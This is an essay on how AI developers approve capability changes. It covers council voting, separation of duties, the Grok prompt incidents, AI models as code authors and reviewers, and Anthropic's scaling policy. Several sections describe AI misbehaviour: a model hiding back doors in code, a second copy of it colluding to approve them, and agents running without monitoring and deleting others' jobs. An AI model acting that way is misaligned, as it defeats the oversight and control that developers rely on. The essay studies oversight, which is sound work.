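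The quorum, the smallest number of members who can hold a valid vote, affects the results considerably. If a council of five can meet with three members and decide by a majority of those present, two approvals are enough. It then passes 10.4% of unsafe changes, nearly twice as many as it would if approval required a majority of the full council. If it always needs three approvals, a meeting of three has to be unanimous, and it refuses 27% of safe changes. Schuett and colleagues warn that a quorum or majority set too high can bias a board towards inaction. A proposer who chooses the meeting date can exploit a low quorum by picking a week when the most sceptical members are away.

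These rules matter little if the company can ignore the council's decisions. An external board can have a contract that makes its decisions binding, although the worst legal consequence of ignoring them is having to pay for breaking the contract. Schuett and colleagues consider it very difficult, if not impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding, and senior management can disband the board. *AI Behind Closed Doors* prefers outside experts because they have fewer conflicts of interest, but concedes that an external board is only as strong as its protection against being overruled or dissolved, citing what happened to OpenAI's previous board of directors. An internal council therefore depends on executives accepting its refusals, though it can make an override embarrassing by insisting that they put it in writing.

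### Evidence from software teams

Surveys of software teams suggest that more approval does not mean fewer failures. *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* reports a survey of almost 1,000 people by DORA, a research programme, now part of Google Cloud, that studies how organisations build and release software. DORA sorted respondents into four groups by how often their teams released software, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly they restored service after a fault, and what share of changes failed. In the lowest-performing group, 46–60% of changes failed, compared with 0–15% in the others.

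Respondents whose organisations required a change advisory board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest group. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower failure rate. The data instead supported the hypothesis that extra approvals slow releases down, so teams release larger batches less often and more of those releases fail. Respondents who clearly understood their approval process, whatever it was, were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group.

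An earlier book from the same research programme, *Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, reported that external approval was correlated with slower releases but not with the failure rate. It concluded that external approval was worse than having no approval process.

The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds. DORA surveyed people once, so it could not tell whether the approvals or the failures came first. Organisations often add approvals because their software keeps failing, as DORA says, and this would produce the same correlation. DORA recruited respondents through its own and its sponsors' contacts, social media and word of mouth, so they mostly came from organisations already familiar with the methods it recommends. The statistical link between approvals and performance was also among the weaker ones in its model. Two of the four performance measures are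 about speed, so a board that delays releases can put a team in a lower group even if it causes no failures.

Puppet and CircleCI's survey has a similar problem. They found that companies with many formal approvals were nine times more likely to have an inefficient process than companies with few. But they defined an efficient process partly as one that needs only one approval, so some of that result follows from the definition.

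A larger difficulty is that these surveys concern ordinary faults. DORA counts a change as failed if it degrades a service and needs a remedy, such as restoring the previous version. Teams see such failures often, can usually undo them and learn from each one, so it makes sense to release small changes quickly and fix the bad ones. That strategy is a poor one when the failure is a model that helps somebody build a weapon. If one release in ten thousand caused severe harm, a team that released every week would wait nearly two centuries, on average, to see one, so surveying its members could not show whether their approval board had prevented any.

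Still, the point about batches probably applies to AI, since a slow council would encourage more bundled updates like the one to GPT-4o. Despite its headline figures, DORA also keeps a role for boards. *Streamlining change approval* recommends that colleagues review individual changes, with help from automated tests, while boards coordinate between teams and weigh in on important trade-offs, such as speed against business risk. Most decisions that deserve a capability council's time are of that kind.

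### Delegation, appeals and emergencies

DORA lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake, and *AI Council Toolkit* proposes that low-risk cases move fast and only hard ones reach the council. The council can let a team leader decide on a defined type of change, within stated limits and for a set period. It remains responsible for those decisions, so it should see a list of them and check a sample. The team leader should not be able to widen the limits or pass the authority on, because the council would then soon lose track of who can approve what.

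Appeals need more care than they usually get. Suppose the council decides by majority, the product team appeals every refusal to the chief executive, and the chief executive judges as well as any one member but gives no weight to the council's view. The chance that an unsafe change passes is 0.058 + 0.942 × 0.2, or about 25%. That is higher than the 20% chance if the chief executive decided alone, because the product team has two chances to get the change approved. If the chief executive had to confirm the council's approvals instead, 1.2% of unsafe changes and 89% of safe ones would pass.

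To limit overrides, a company could let its board of directors overturn a decision only with the same voting majority as the body that made it, an option Schuett and colleagues mention. A council can also refuse to hear appeals without new evidence, and it can let the assessor appeal against approvals, since otherwise nobody might. The product team will contest a refusal it dislikes, but the people a bad approval might harm rarely know about it. This is especially true of internal use, because legal duties attach mainly when a developer releases a system externally, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out.

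Emergencies such as the GPT-4o update can require action before a quorum can meet. Meta's Oversight Board gives at least eight weeks' notice of an in-person meeting and two days' notice of a remote one, though it can shorten the two days in an imminent emergency. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board cannot respond properly to emergencies if it cannot call a special meeting, or can call one only at the company's request.

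The simplest rule for emergencies is to let one person on duty switch a system off, restore an earlier version or tighten a safeguard, and have the council review the decision later. Widening a permission is riskier but sometimes necessary, as when an agent needs access to a system to repair it. That could require approval from two people, neither of whom made the request, and the permission should expire within a day. DORA would rather make the normal process fast enough for emergencies too, so that people aren't tempted to call every urgent request an emergency. This works for routine changes, but not if the normal process includes a week of tests on a new model.

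### Authority over the coding agent

The software company could divide the powers as follows. Its council has five members, and the chair signs each decision.

| Action | Who recommends | Who decides | Who may veto | Who may reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End confirmation of each release, switch models, confirm in batches of fifty, or open customer records | An assessor from outside the product team | The council, with four of five votes | The head of security | The council or the chief executive, by withdrawing approval |
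| Add a code-layout rule to the system prompt | The engineer who screens it | The engineering team leader, with a written reason | Any council member | The council |
| Release a spelling correction within the approved range | The automated checks | Nobody; the council approved the range in advance | Any engineer | The council, by ending the range |
| Suspend the agent or restore confirmation | Anyone | Any engineer on duty | Nobody | The council, with four votes |
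| Widen a permission in an emergency, for up to 24 hours | The engineer on duty | Two senior managers who did not ask for it | The head of security | Any engineer on duty, or the council |
| Overturn a refusal by the council | The product team, with new evidence | The board of directors, with at least four-fifths of its votes | Nobody | The board of directors |

The head of product can propose changes and appeal refusals, but a chat message from her does not count as approval. The security team has a veto. If the head of security is as fallible as the council's members and judges independently, the veto lowers the share of unsafe changes that pass from 0.7% to 0.1%, but also lowers the share of safe changes that pass from 91.9% to 82.7%.

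## Separation of duties

Separation of duties is the rule that no one person controls every step of a sensitive action. Without it, an engineer could release a change without asking the head of security, whose veto would then do little good. The veto is also weak if the head of product sets the head of security's bonus, but separation of duties doesn't address that problem. The rule protects against one careless, dishonest or deceived person, though two people who conspire can still defeat it.

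Least privilege is a different rule, which limits each person to the permissions their job requires. Separation of duties would forbid the software company from giving a senior engineer permission to write, approve and release code, but least privilege would allow it if the company decided that her job required all three.

A second signature from a subordinate adds little protection, because a junior engineer will probably sign a release that their boss hands them. The company still has to wait for the second approval.

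Separation of duties concerns which steps each person controls, while organisational independence concerns whom they answer to. Two engineers on one team can separate their duties even if they answer to the same manager. An outside auditor who inspects a tenth of all releases a month later is independent, but the audit does not prevent one engineer from making every release alone.

### Origins in computing and accounting

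*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists "separation of privilege" among its principles for secure systems. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people, organisations or programs can hold the keys, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. The passage, quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege* (2005), credits R. Needham with the observation in 1973. An engineer who holds both keys can still open the lock alone, so an organisation also needs a rule about who holds them.

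Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, took separation of duties from accounting. Military computer security was mostly about keeping secrets, while businesses worried more about false data. A company that buys goods therefore has different people place the order, record the delivery and authorise the payment, so a clerk who invents an order can be caught when no delivery is recorded. *Commercial Security*, a summary of their argument, notes that a company can also count its stock and compare the result with the computer's figures.

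In Clark and Wilson's model, people can alter important data only through certified procedures, each of which writes enough to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct what happened. The computer holds a list of who may run which procedure on which data, and somebody certifies that the list separates duties properly. A person who can certify a procedure is not allowed to run it. For an AI developer, this would mean that the engineer who certifies a release script does not also run it on the live system.

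NIST SP 800-53, the source of CM-3, contains a general rule on separating duties and a version for system changes. Under control AC-5, an organisation identifies the duties that need separating, documents them and sets people's access to match. Under CM-5, it defines, approves and enforces limits on who can access a system to change it. CM-5 has an optional addition, dual authorisation, under which selected changes need two qualified people. NIST suggests rotating these people to make collusion harder. It expects both to have the skill to judge the change but does not require them to have different managers.

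Anthropic (2026) still lists a similar control among its non-binding security plans from October 2024. The company planned to end permanent, high-level access to its model weights by using multi-party authorisation and mandatory code review. Staff would get temporary access after giving a justification and getting an employee's approval.

### Five duties for one change

A capability change needs a proposer, an assessor, a decider, an implementer, and a record keeper who controls the decision record and the logs. One person can sometimes hold two of these roles.

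| Pair | Same person? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer and decider | Never | One person could make a request and grant it |
| Proposer and assessor | Never | The proposer could choose tests that the change will pass |
| Proposer and record keeper | Never | The proposer could widen the approval afterwards |
| Decider and implementer | Never | One person could approve and release a change before anyone else saw it |
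| Decider and record keeper | Never | The decider could improve the stated reasons after an accident |
| Implementer and record keeper | Never | The implementer could release one version and record another |
| Proposer and implementer | Yes, if the release system accepts only the approved version | The engineer who wrote a change often knows best how to release it |
| Assessor and decider | In a small organisation | The cost is that nobody takes a second look at the test results |
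| Assessor and implementer | In a small organisation | The assessor may be tempted to skip a late test to meet the release date |
| Assessor and record keeper | In a small organisation | The assessor could hide a test that missed something |

An organisation needs at least three people to follow these rules, because the proposer, the decider and the record keeper must all be different. One person can propose and implement, another can assess and decide, and the third keeps the record. A start-up with two employees would need an outsider, perhaps a board member who controls the account that holds the logs.

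The rules apply only to changes that add a capability or weaken a safeguard, so an engineer on duty can still suspend the coding agent without anyone else's approval.

Software usually writes the logs, so whoever can alter that software or switch it off controls the record. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes an example. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a flag meant only for internal use disabled the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping people build biological weapons. The same flag disabled the logging, so the problem went unnoticed for eleven months. From May 2025 to April 2026, roughly 50,000 people working through outside vendors generated about 133 million exchanges without the filters, and none of those exchanges reached a review mechanism. Anthropic later had a model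 search the transcripts, and its staff read the few dozen that looked most worrying. They found no clearly concerning misuse.

### Fixed roles or a check on each change

The simplest way to separate duties is by job. One group of engineers writes changes, another approves them, and nobody belongs to both. An auditor can check this by comparing two lists of names. The drawback is that in a team of six, the approvers may be the people who know the agent best, and they can't write changes to it.

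An organisation can instead check each change, so that an engineer can write some changes and approve others but never approve her own. Nash and Poland described such a policy from commercial practice. The policy was efficient to implement in practice, although mechanisms based on the US government's security criteria of the time could not implement it on their own. Nash and Poland also examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions, which separated duties sensibly but did not meet Clark and Wilson's rules. A control that departs from a published model is therefore not necessarily bad.

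Checking each change requires more of the software, which must detect when two accounts belong to the same person and treat an approver who rewrites ten lines during the review as an author. Two friends can also approve each other's work all year without any single record looking wrong. Choosing approvers at random would help prevent this.

Fixed roles are probably better for full council decisions, because the council makes few of them and a permanent assessor gets better at testing. Checks on each change suit routine work, where a small team can't spare anyone for a permanent role.

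### Rules that software enforces

A company can write in its handbook that every change needs approval, or it can build a release system that refuses unapproved changes, as the stricter version of CM-3 requires. For the coding agent, such a system could work like this:

1. The proposer submits the exact code, prompt or permission setting. The system computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the content.
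2. The assessor's report and the council's approval both cite that fingerprint.
3. Before the release, the system compares the fingerprints and checks that different people with the right roles proposed, assessed and approved the change.
4. If any check fails, the system refuses the release and logs the attempt.

The handbook would usually produce the same result. The difference matters when an engineer is sure she is right but everyone who could approve the change is asleep.

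Enforcement gives the release system's administrators a great deal of power. If one of them can switch off the check, release a change and switch the check back on, that person controls every step. Changes to the check therefore need at least as much approval as the changes it covers.

The check also works only on changes that go through it. If staff can edit the system prompt in a separate control panel, even a perfect check on code will miss those edits. Software also cannot make approvers read the changes they approve.

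### The Grok changes of 2025

xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, had three public failures in 2025 after changes to the chatbot's instructions. Most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from xAI, which had an interest in blaming one employee or some old code.

In February, users found that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources that accused Donald Trump or xAI's head, Elon Musk, of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. He said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the change once users pointed it out. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet fully absorbed xAI's culture. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why a new employee could change the prompt without anyone else's approval.

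In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to xAI, the change had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes. In its statement, xAI did not identify the person or explain how they got round the review. It promised further checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub and announced a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

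In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Novak (2026), in *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'*, attributes this and several other episodes to Musk's tinkering. xAI instead said that an update late on 7 July, to code upstream of the chatbot, had restored a set of obsolete instructions. These included instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. The update was active for 16 hours. xAI said it had removed the old code and restructured the system, and that it would publish the new prompt.

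These are different failures. In February, by xAI's account, one person controlled every step. In May there was a rule, but somebody could get round it. xAI did not call the July update unauthorised, and did not say who had reviewed it. Two engineers may well have approved it without realising that the old instructions would come with it. If so, separating their duties would not have helped, but testing the whole chatbot before the release might have.

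Publishing the prompts lets outsiders oversee changes, but only after they are live and only in the text that xAI publishes. *How Grok was Freed*, by aicentral, reproduced what looked like an edit to the public file that removed an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. aicentral blamed that line for the July episode but could not vouch for the file. xAI blamed the obsolete instructions. If xAI was right, someone could have read the published prompt closely without foreseeing the problem.

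Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the checks that xAI promised in May 2025 exist. The company now calls itself SpaceXSI (*Terms of Service*, 2026). Later reports about it concern decisions by its leaders more than actions by lone employees. HuffPost Greece's *Η xAI εκπαίδευσε το Grok του Μασκ με υλικό σεξουαλικής βίας*, which summarises a Washington Post investigation, reports that xAI loosened its filters on sexual content despite internal warnings about legal and ethical risks. Its safety team had only a few people at the time. After Grok produced sexualised images of real women on a large scale, xAI announced stronger safeguards. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) recalls Musk saying that xAI has no safety department because everyone is responsible for safety. If that is accurate, xAI may have nobody whose job is to assess changes that others want.

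### Independence of pay, reporting line and career

A release system can check that the assessor is not the proposer, but not whether the assessor is free to give bad news. At the software company, the assessor might get a bonus when the product launches on time, report to the head of product, or hope to join the product team next year. In each case the company has separated the duties, but the assessor may well still tell it what the product team wants it to hear.

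The remedies are fairly ordinary. The assessor's pay should not depend on launches, and someone outside the product team should decide the assessor's promotions. The executive whose projects they assess should need someone else's agreement to dismiss or reassign them. Staff also need a safe way to report their managers for ignoring the rules. In February 2026, Anthropic expanded the reporting channels in its policy against retaliation and added a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations.

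The people who built a model usually know best how to bring out its abilities, so an assessor who never talks to them may run a weak test and miss those abilities. It seems better to let the proposer's team help with testing, as long as the assessor chooses which tests to run and writes the report.

The Institute of Internal Auditors' three lines model arranges these roles across a whole company, and Schuett has applied it to AI developers. The first line is the people who do the work and manage its risks, such as research and product teams. The second line supports and challenges them, and includes specialists in risk, security and legal compliance. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two.

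The coding agent's product team belongs to the first line, and the assessor and the head of security belong to the second. An internal auditor would check a sample of past changes to see whether the assessor really chose the tests and whether anyone released a change before the council approved it. The auditor should not sit on the council, since they would then be auditing their own votes.

Schuett thinks internal auditors could also be a contact point for whistleblowers, which is useful when an assessor's own manager is the problem. He acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise a bad practice. The last problem may be the hardest to solve at an AI company, because an accountant can spot a missing signature but may not be able to tell whether the test that was signed off was any good.

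### An AI system as author and reviewer

By August 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into the company's production systems, according to The Next Web. A version of Claude also reviewed proposed code changes. thezvi infers that people no longer do most of Anthropic's internal code reviews, though Anthropic does not state this outright in its report.

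Two copies of a model cannot see each other's thinking, but they come from the same training. Suppose a model puts a serious fault into five of every hundred changes it writes. A reviewer that misses a fifth of faults, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the author's, lets through one faulty change per hundred. If the reviewer is instead the same model, and half the faults come from a misunderstanding that both copies share, it misses all of those and a fifth of the rest, so three faulty changes get through. Adding a third copy would not solve this problem of shared judgement, which also weakens a council's votes.

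The arithmetic assumes honest mistakes. Anthropic also assesses the risk that a model might hide a back door in code to help a future model. If a model would do that, a second copy of it may be willing to approve the code. A model from another developer would be a better reviewer for both honest mistakes and deliberate back doors, though models trained on similar data may still share some blind spots.

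Responsibility is also less clear when agents write and approve changes. Saltzer and Schroeder define a "principal" as the entity in a computer system that receives authorisations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. If an engineer uses her permissions to run one agent that writes a change and another that approves it, the system should count them as one principal. Agents can also start other agents. thezvi describes an incident in Anthropic's report in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agents it started ran without permission checks or monitoring. The problem was discovered when an agent deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident.

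Anthropic also tried using a model to check the company's risk assessment. It gave a copy of Mythos 5, one of the models assessed, access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft section on misalignment misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review, which took 24 minutes, opened by disclosing the conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models".

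According to The Next Web, the model that reviewed the section found it candid and largely faithful but made three criticisms. It said that one part was more reassuring than the full record supported, that a mechanism the section relied on for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed, and that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that could have been described more abstractly. Anthropic published the criticisms, called them fair, and said that the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time. The model could only make recommendations, and Anthropic released the report despite its criticisms.

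The model's criticisms are more useful than its praise. Whatever the model's motives, Anthropic's staff can check the records to verify a claim that a mechanism failed. Praise is weakest as evidence in the most important case, where the model is hiding something, because such a model would also call the assessment candid.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the same section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that the model had. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. In a harsher review of a different section of Anthropic's February report, on the risks of automated research,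 METR (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. A developer has good reason to use both kinds of reviewer, since an outsider has less reason to be lenient but can search less of the record.

An AI system can reasonably run an assessor's tests, carry out a release that people have approved, or pause a change and give its reasons. It is a poor choice for deciding whether to approve a change, because it loses nothing if the decision is wrong, and whoever controls its instructions may control what it decides.

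If the council refuses to end the engineer's check on the coding agent, the product team may propose a second agent to replace the engineer as reviewer. The company could test this agent alongside the engineer for a few months by planting faults in the code. If both agents use the same model, the faults should come from people or another model, since the reviewing agent needs to catch mistakes it would not have thought of itself. The product team shouldn't know where the faults are or be able to edit the reviewing agent's prompt.

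## Approval at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer make most of the decisions about capability changes. No single council votes on them. The board of directors and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, oversee the two decision-makers. The rules are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026.

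Anthropic's non-binding security plans from October 2024 also mention an "Executive Risk Council", which would oversee security programmes rather than decide on models.

### From draft to decision

Most of the procedure concerns Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report describes what the company's models can do, what safeguards it has, how much risk remains, and why Anthropic believes the benefits justify that risk. It must cover at least four dangers: help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, help with new kinds, sabotage by a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend), and the automation of research, especially AI research.

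The policy sets out four steps:

1. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the officer receive the report with the feedback. They decide whether the assessment is adequate, and what it means for plans to develop or deploy models.
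4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Trust.

The two deciders can reject a colleague's objection, but they can't withhold it from the people who oversee them, because the feedback is sent to those people too. The policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between the two deciders.

The board and the Trust normally learn of a decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. They have to give explicit approval only when a "marginal risk analysis", an argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little risk because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, plays a major role in the case for going ahead. Suppose a report finds that a model could help a well-funded team design a new pathogen, but that two competitors already sell models that are just as useful. If Anthropic's case for releasing its model rests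 largely on that fact, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. Whenever Anthropic uses such an argument, even in a minor role, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The extra approval seems well placed, because any company in a race can argue that others will do the same thing anyway, and Anthropic's competitors can make that argument about Anthropic. But the policy doesn't specify who judges whether the comparison played a "major" role. The chief executive and the officer will probably make that judgment, which means they would decide whether anyone else gets a vote.

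### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

When Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023, it gave the trustees no financial stake in the company. The trustees elect their own successors and can choose some of the company's directors, a share that was due to grow to a majority. Choosing directors may be the Trust's strongest power, since a board can replace a chief executive, but using it over a single model would be drastic.

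Version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, gave the Trust some smaller powers. The Trust can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, in public or in private, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly.

| Matter | Who decides | Role of the board | Role of the Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Learns afterwards | Learns afterwards |
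| Risk Report that relies heavily on comparison with competitors | Chief executive and officer | Must also approve | Must also approve |
| Developing or deploying a particular model | Officer, with the chief executive where the plan follows from a Risk Report | None set out | Receives briefings |
| Choice of outside reviewers | Anthropic | Gives advice | Must also approve |
| Change to the policy | Board, on a proposal from the chief executive and officer | Decides | Gives advice |

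The policy gives neither the board nor the Trust explicit power to reverse an ordinary decision. The board could presumably reverse one anyway, since it is in charge of the company, but the Trust would have to persuade the directors.

### Approving a report and approving a model

A Risk Report covers many models at once, and its schedule does not depend on when any of them is ready. It describes the situation as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. Suppose Anthropic publishes a report on 1 February with a coverage date of 2 January, and staff start using a new model on 3 January. The next report may not appear until 1 August, so staff could use the model for almost seven months before a Risk Report covers it. Anthropic never has to include an internal model that poses no significantly greater risk than earlier ones.

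Anthropic has to publish an analysis sooner for a model that goes well beyond those it has already analysed. When it releases a significantly more capable model to the public, it must publish the analysis with the release. For an internal model, it has 30 days after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research, and by then staff may have been using the model for some time. In April 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of a single model, Mythos Preview, and rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

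The Responsible Scaling Officer decides on individual models, under a separate duty to approve "relevant model development or deployment decisions". The officer also interprets the policy, and can therefore determine which decisions are relevant enough to need the officer's approval.

One officer proposes changes to the policy, checks major contracts against it, oversees how the company carries it out, and receives reports of violations. This makes one person clearly accountable, but the policy does not prevent the officer from also running a research team or specify whom the officer reports to. An officer who reports to the chief executive may find it hard to refuse something the chief executive wants, and the second signature on a Risk Report would then add little.

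Smaller capability changes don't fit either procedure well. It isn't clear that giving an internal agent a new tool or a wider permission counts as a "model deployment decision". For safeguards, Anthropic promises either to keep its practice in line with the last Risk Report or to track and report noteworthy changes. It also says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. The overseers may therefore first learn of a weakened safeguard from the next report, months after the change.

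### Before staff use a model

The policy has no list of tests that a model must pass before staff may use it. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report includes about a page on a "pre-internal-deployment review process". This placement makes sense because a misaligned model could start to sabotage its developer's work as soon as staff let it write code, long before any customer sees it.

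The August report also covers an unreleased model that Anthropic calls "Model 2". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff use it "heavily" for coding and agentic work, and it showed a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of many exploratory models that it trains and evaluates but does not intend to release.

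When staff start using a significantly riskier model between reports, Anthropic has to explain in the next Risk Report how it made that decision and discuss whether the decision still looks reasonable given what it has learned since. Few approval procedures require this kind of review, but it would be a good habit for any council because new information can show that a decision was riskier than it seemed. The weakness is that the chief executive and the officer approve the report, so they have the final say on how it describes their own earlier decisions.

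### Readers, complaints and outside checks

Until July 2026, every employee with regular clearance was entitled to read the full Risk Report. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, and everyone else with regular clearance gets a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says it made the change because the company is growing and some information is both important to the risk assessment and highly sensitive. Anthropic must now also disclose each redaction in the public version, at least in general terms.

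Two hundred people are still a large audience for a document about a company's weak points, and any of them could notice if the public version left out something important. But Anthropic chooses the readers, and the policy does not require them to come from different teams. The choice matters because an engineer who maintains a filter is much more likely than someone who works on billing to notice that a description of it is too flattering.

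Staff can report possible breaches of the policy, anonymously or under their own names. They have a choice of recipients, including the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy has no such rule for complaints about the chief executive, although the chief executive shares the final decision on every Risk Report.

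Anthropic must investigate each complaint promptly and document what it finds. The board receives a quarterly update on all complaints, substantiated or not, and hears promptly about any substantiated complaint that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic also promises to protect complainants from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

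About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not of whether its decisions were right. Anthropic's own look back at its first year under the policy, published in October 2024, gives an idea of what such a review can find. The company had completed one set of evaluations three days late, and some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it try a problem several times and keeping the best answer. A procedural reviewer will easily catch late evaluations, but finding weak ones takes someone who understands the tests. The weak evaluations were the more serious problem because they could make a dangerous model look safe.

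### The 2026 rewrite

The first version of the policy, in 2023, gave decision-makers less discretion. It defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last before the rewrite, Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place.

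Under version 2, Anthropic also had to do a comprehensive assessment once a model's "effective compute", which counts better methods as well as more computing, had grown fourfold, or after six months of accumulated improvements from further training. Anthropic had to make a positive case that the model was far enough from the capability thresholds, and staff gathered the evidence in a Capability Report and a Safeguards Report.

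Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, introduced the periodic Risk Reports. It also separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic describes its governance commitments as similar to the earlier ones, so the larger change is in the question decision-makers must answer. They previously had to establish whether the safeguards met a standard the company had set in advance, but now they have to judge whether the benefits justify the remaining risk, which makes it much easier to talk themselves into approving.

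Anthropic still commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both of which involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that can automate AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
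- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Both depend on knowing a lot about competitors, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic may also pause whenever it thinks doing so is appropriate.

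Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others go ahead, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Fortune (2026) quoted Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone". Anthropic had also found that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid and that the thresholds had become hard to apply. When it concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its research thresholds, it admitted that this conclusion required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

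The first argument depends on how competitors would respond to a pause. If they would carry on at the same speed, Anthropic would lose influence and gain little by pausing. If they are hurrying partly because of Anthropic, a pause might slow them down too. The old promise was also useful whatever competitors did, because outsiders could check whether Anthropic had kept it.

Critics mostly object to the loss of that promise. Fortune concluded that the new policy leaves Anthropic "significantly less constrained by its own rules". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argued more sharply that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. He called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time and outsiders have to trust the company. He also cited Peter Wildeford's view that Anthropic's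 experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed if the company is in the lead and still does not meet the standards it recommends for everyone.

Anthropic put five versions of the policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. One gave the Trust more power, while another reduced the number of employees who see the full report. The changes to definitions may matter more than either. Versions 3.1 and 3.4 both revised the threshold for automated AI research, which determines whether a model counts as "highly capable". Under the latest wording, a model that makes research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be does not cross the threshold if the overall pace of AI progress is steady or slowing. Anthropic wants to detect the point when AI progress starts to accelerate itself, which is a fair reason for the change. But the commitments to delay depend on this definition,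 so narrowing it also narrows them. The board must at least approve changes to the policy.

Some of the criticism may have been too pessimistic about the reports themselves. By August, thezvi had written that he had been wrong to be sceptical of them, and that Anthropic was revealing a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that it did not have to disclose.

### METR's reviews

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* critically reviews part of the February report. The reviewers also saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of their questions. METR tried to indicate where this private evidence had informed its conclusions, which helps readers see which ones they cannot fully check.

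In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios. METR published its review of that section of Anthropic's report on 20 October, more than two months after the report came out. The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, call their review "relatively lightweight". When they agreed to do it, Anthropic had not yet announced wider access for independent evaluators, and they expect different terms in future.

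The terms for METR's review did not meet the policy's standard for a full external review. In a full review, the reviewers must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Anthropic did not use its right to veto METR's review, but reviewers who know about a veto may word their criticism more gently. The policy requires a full review when a report on a highly capable model has redactions that would prevent a reader from judging its conclusions. Anthropic must also arrange an external review of all or part of a report if the Trust asks for one.

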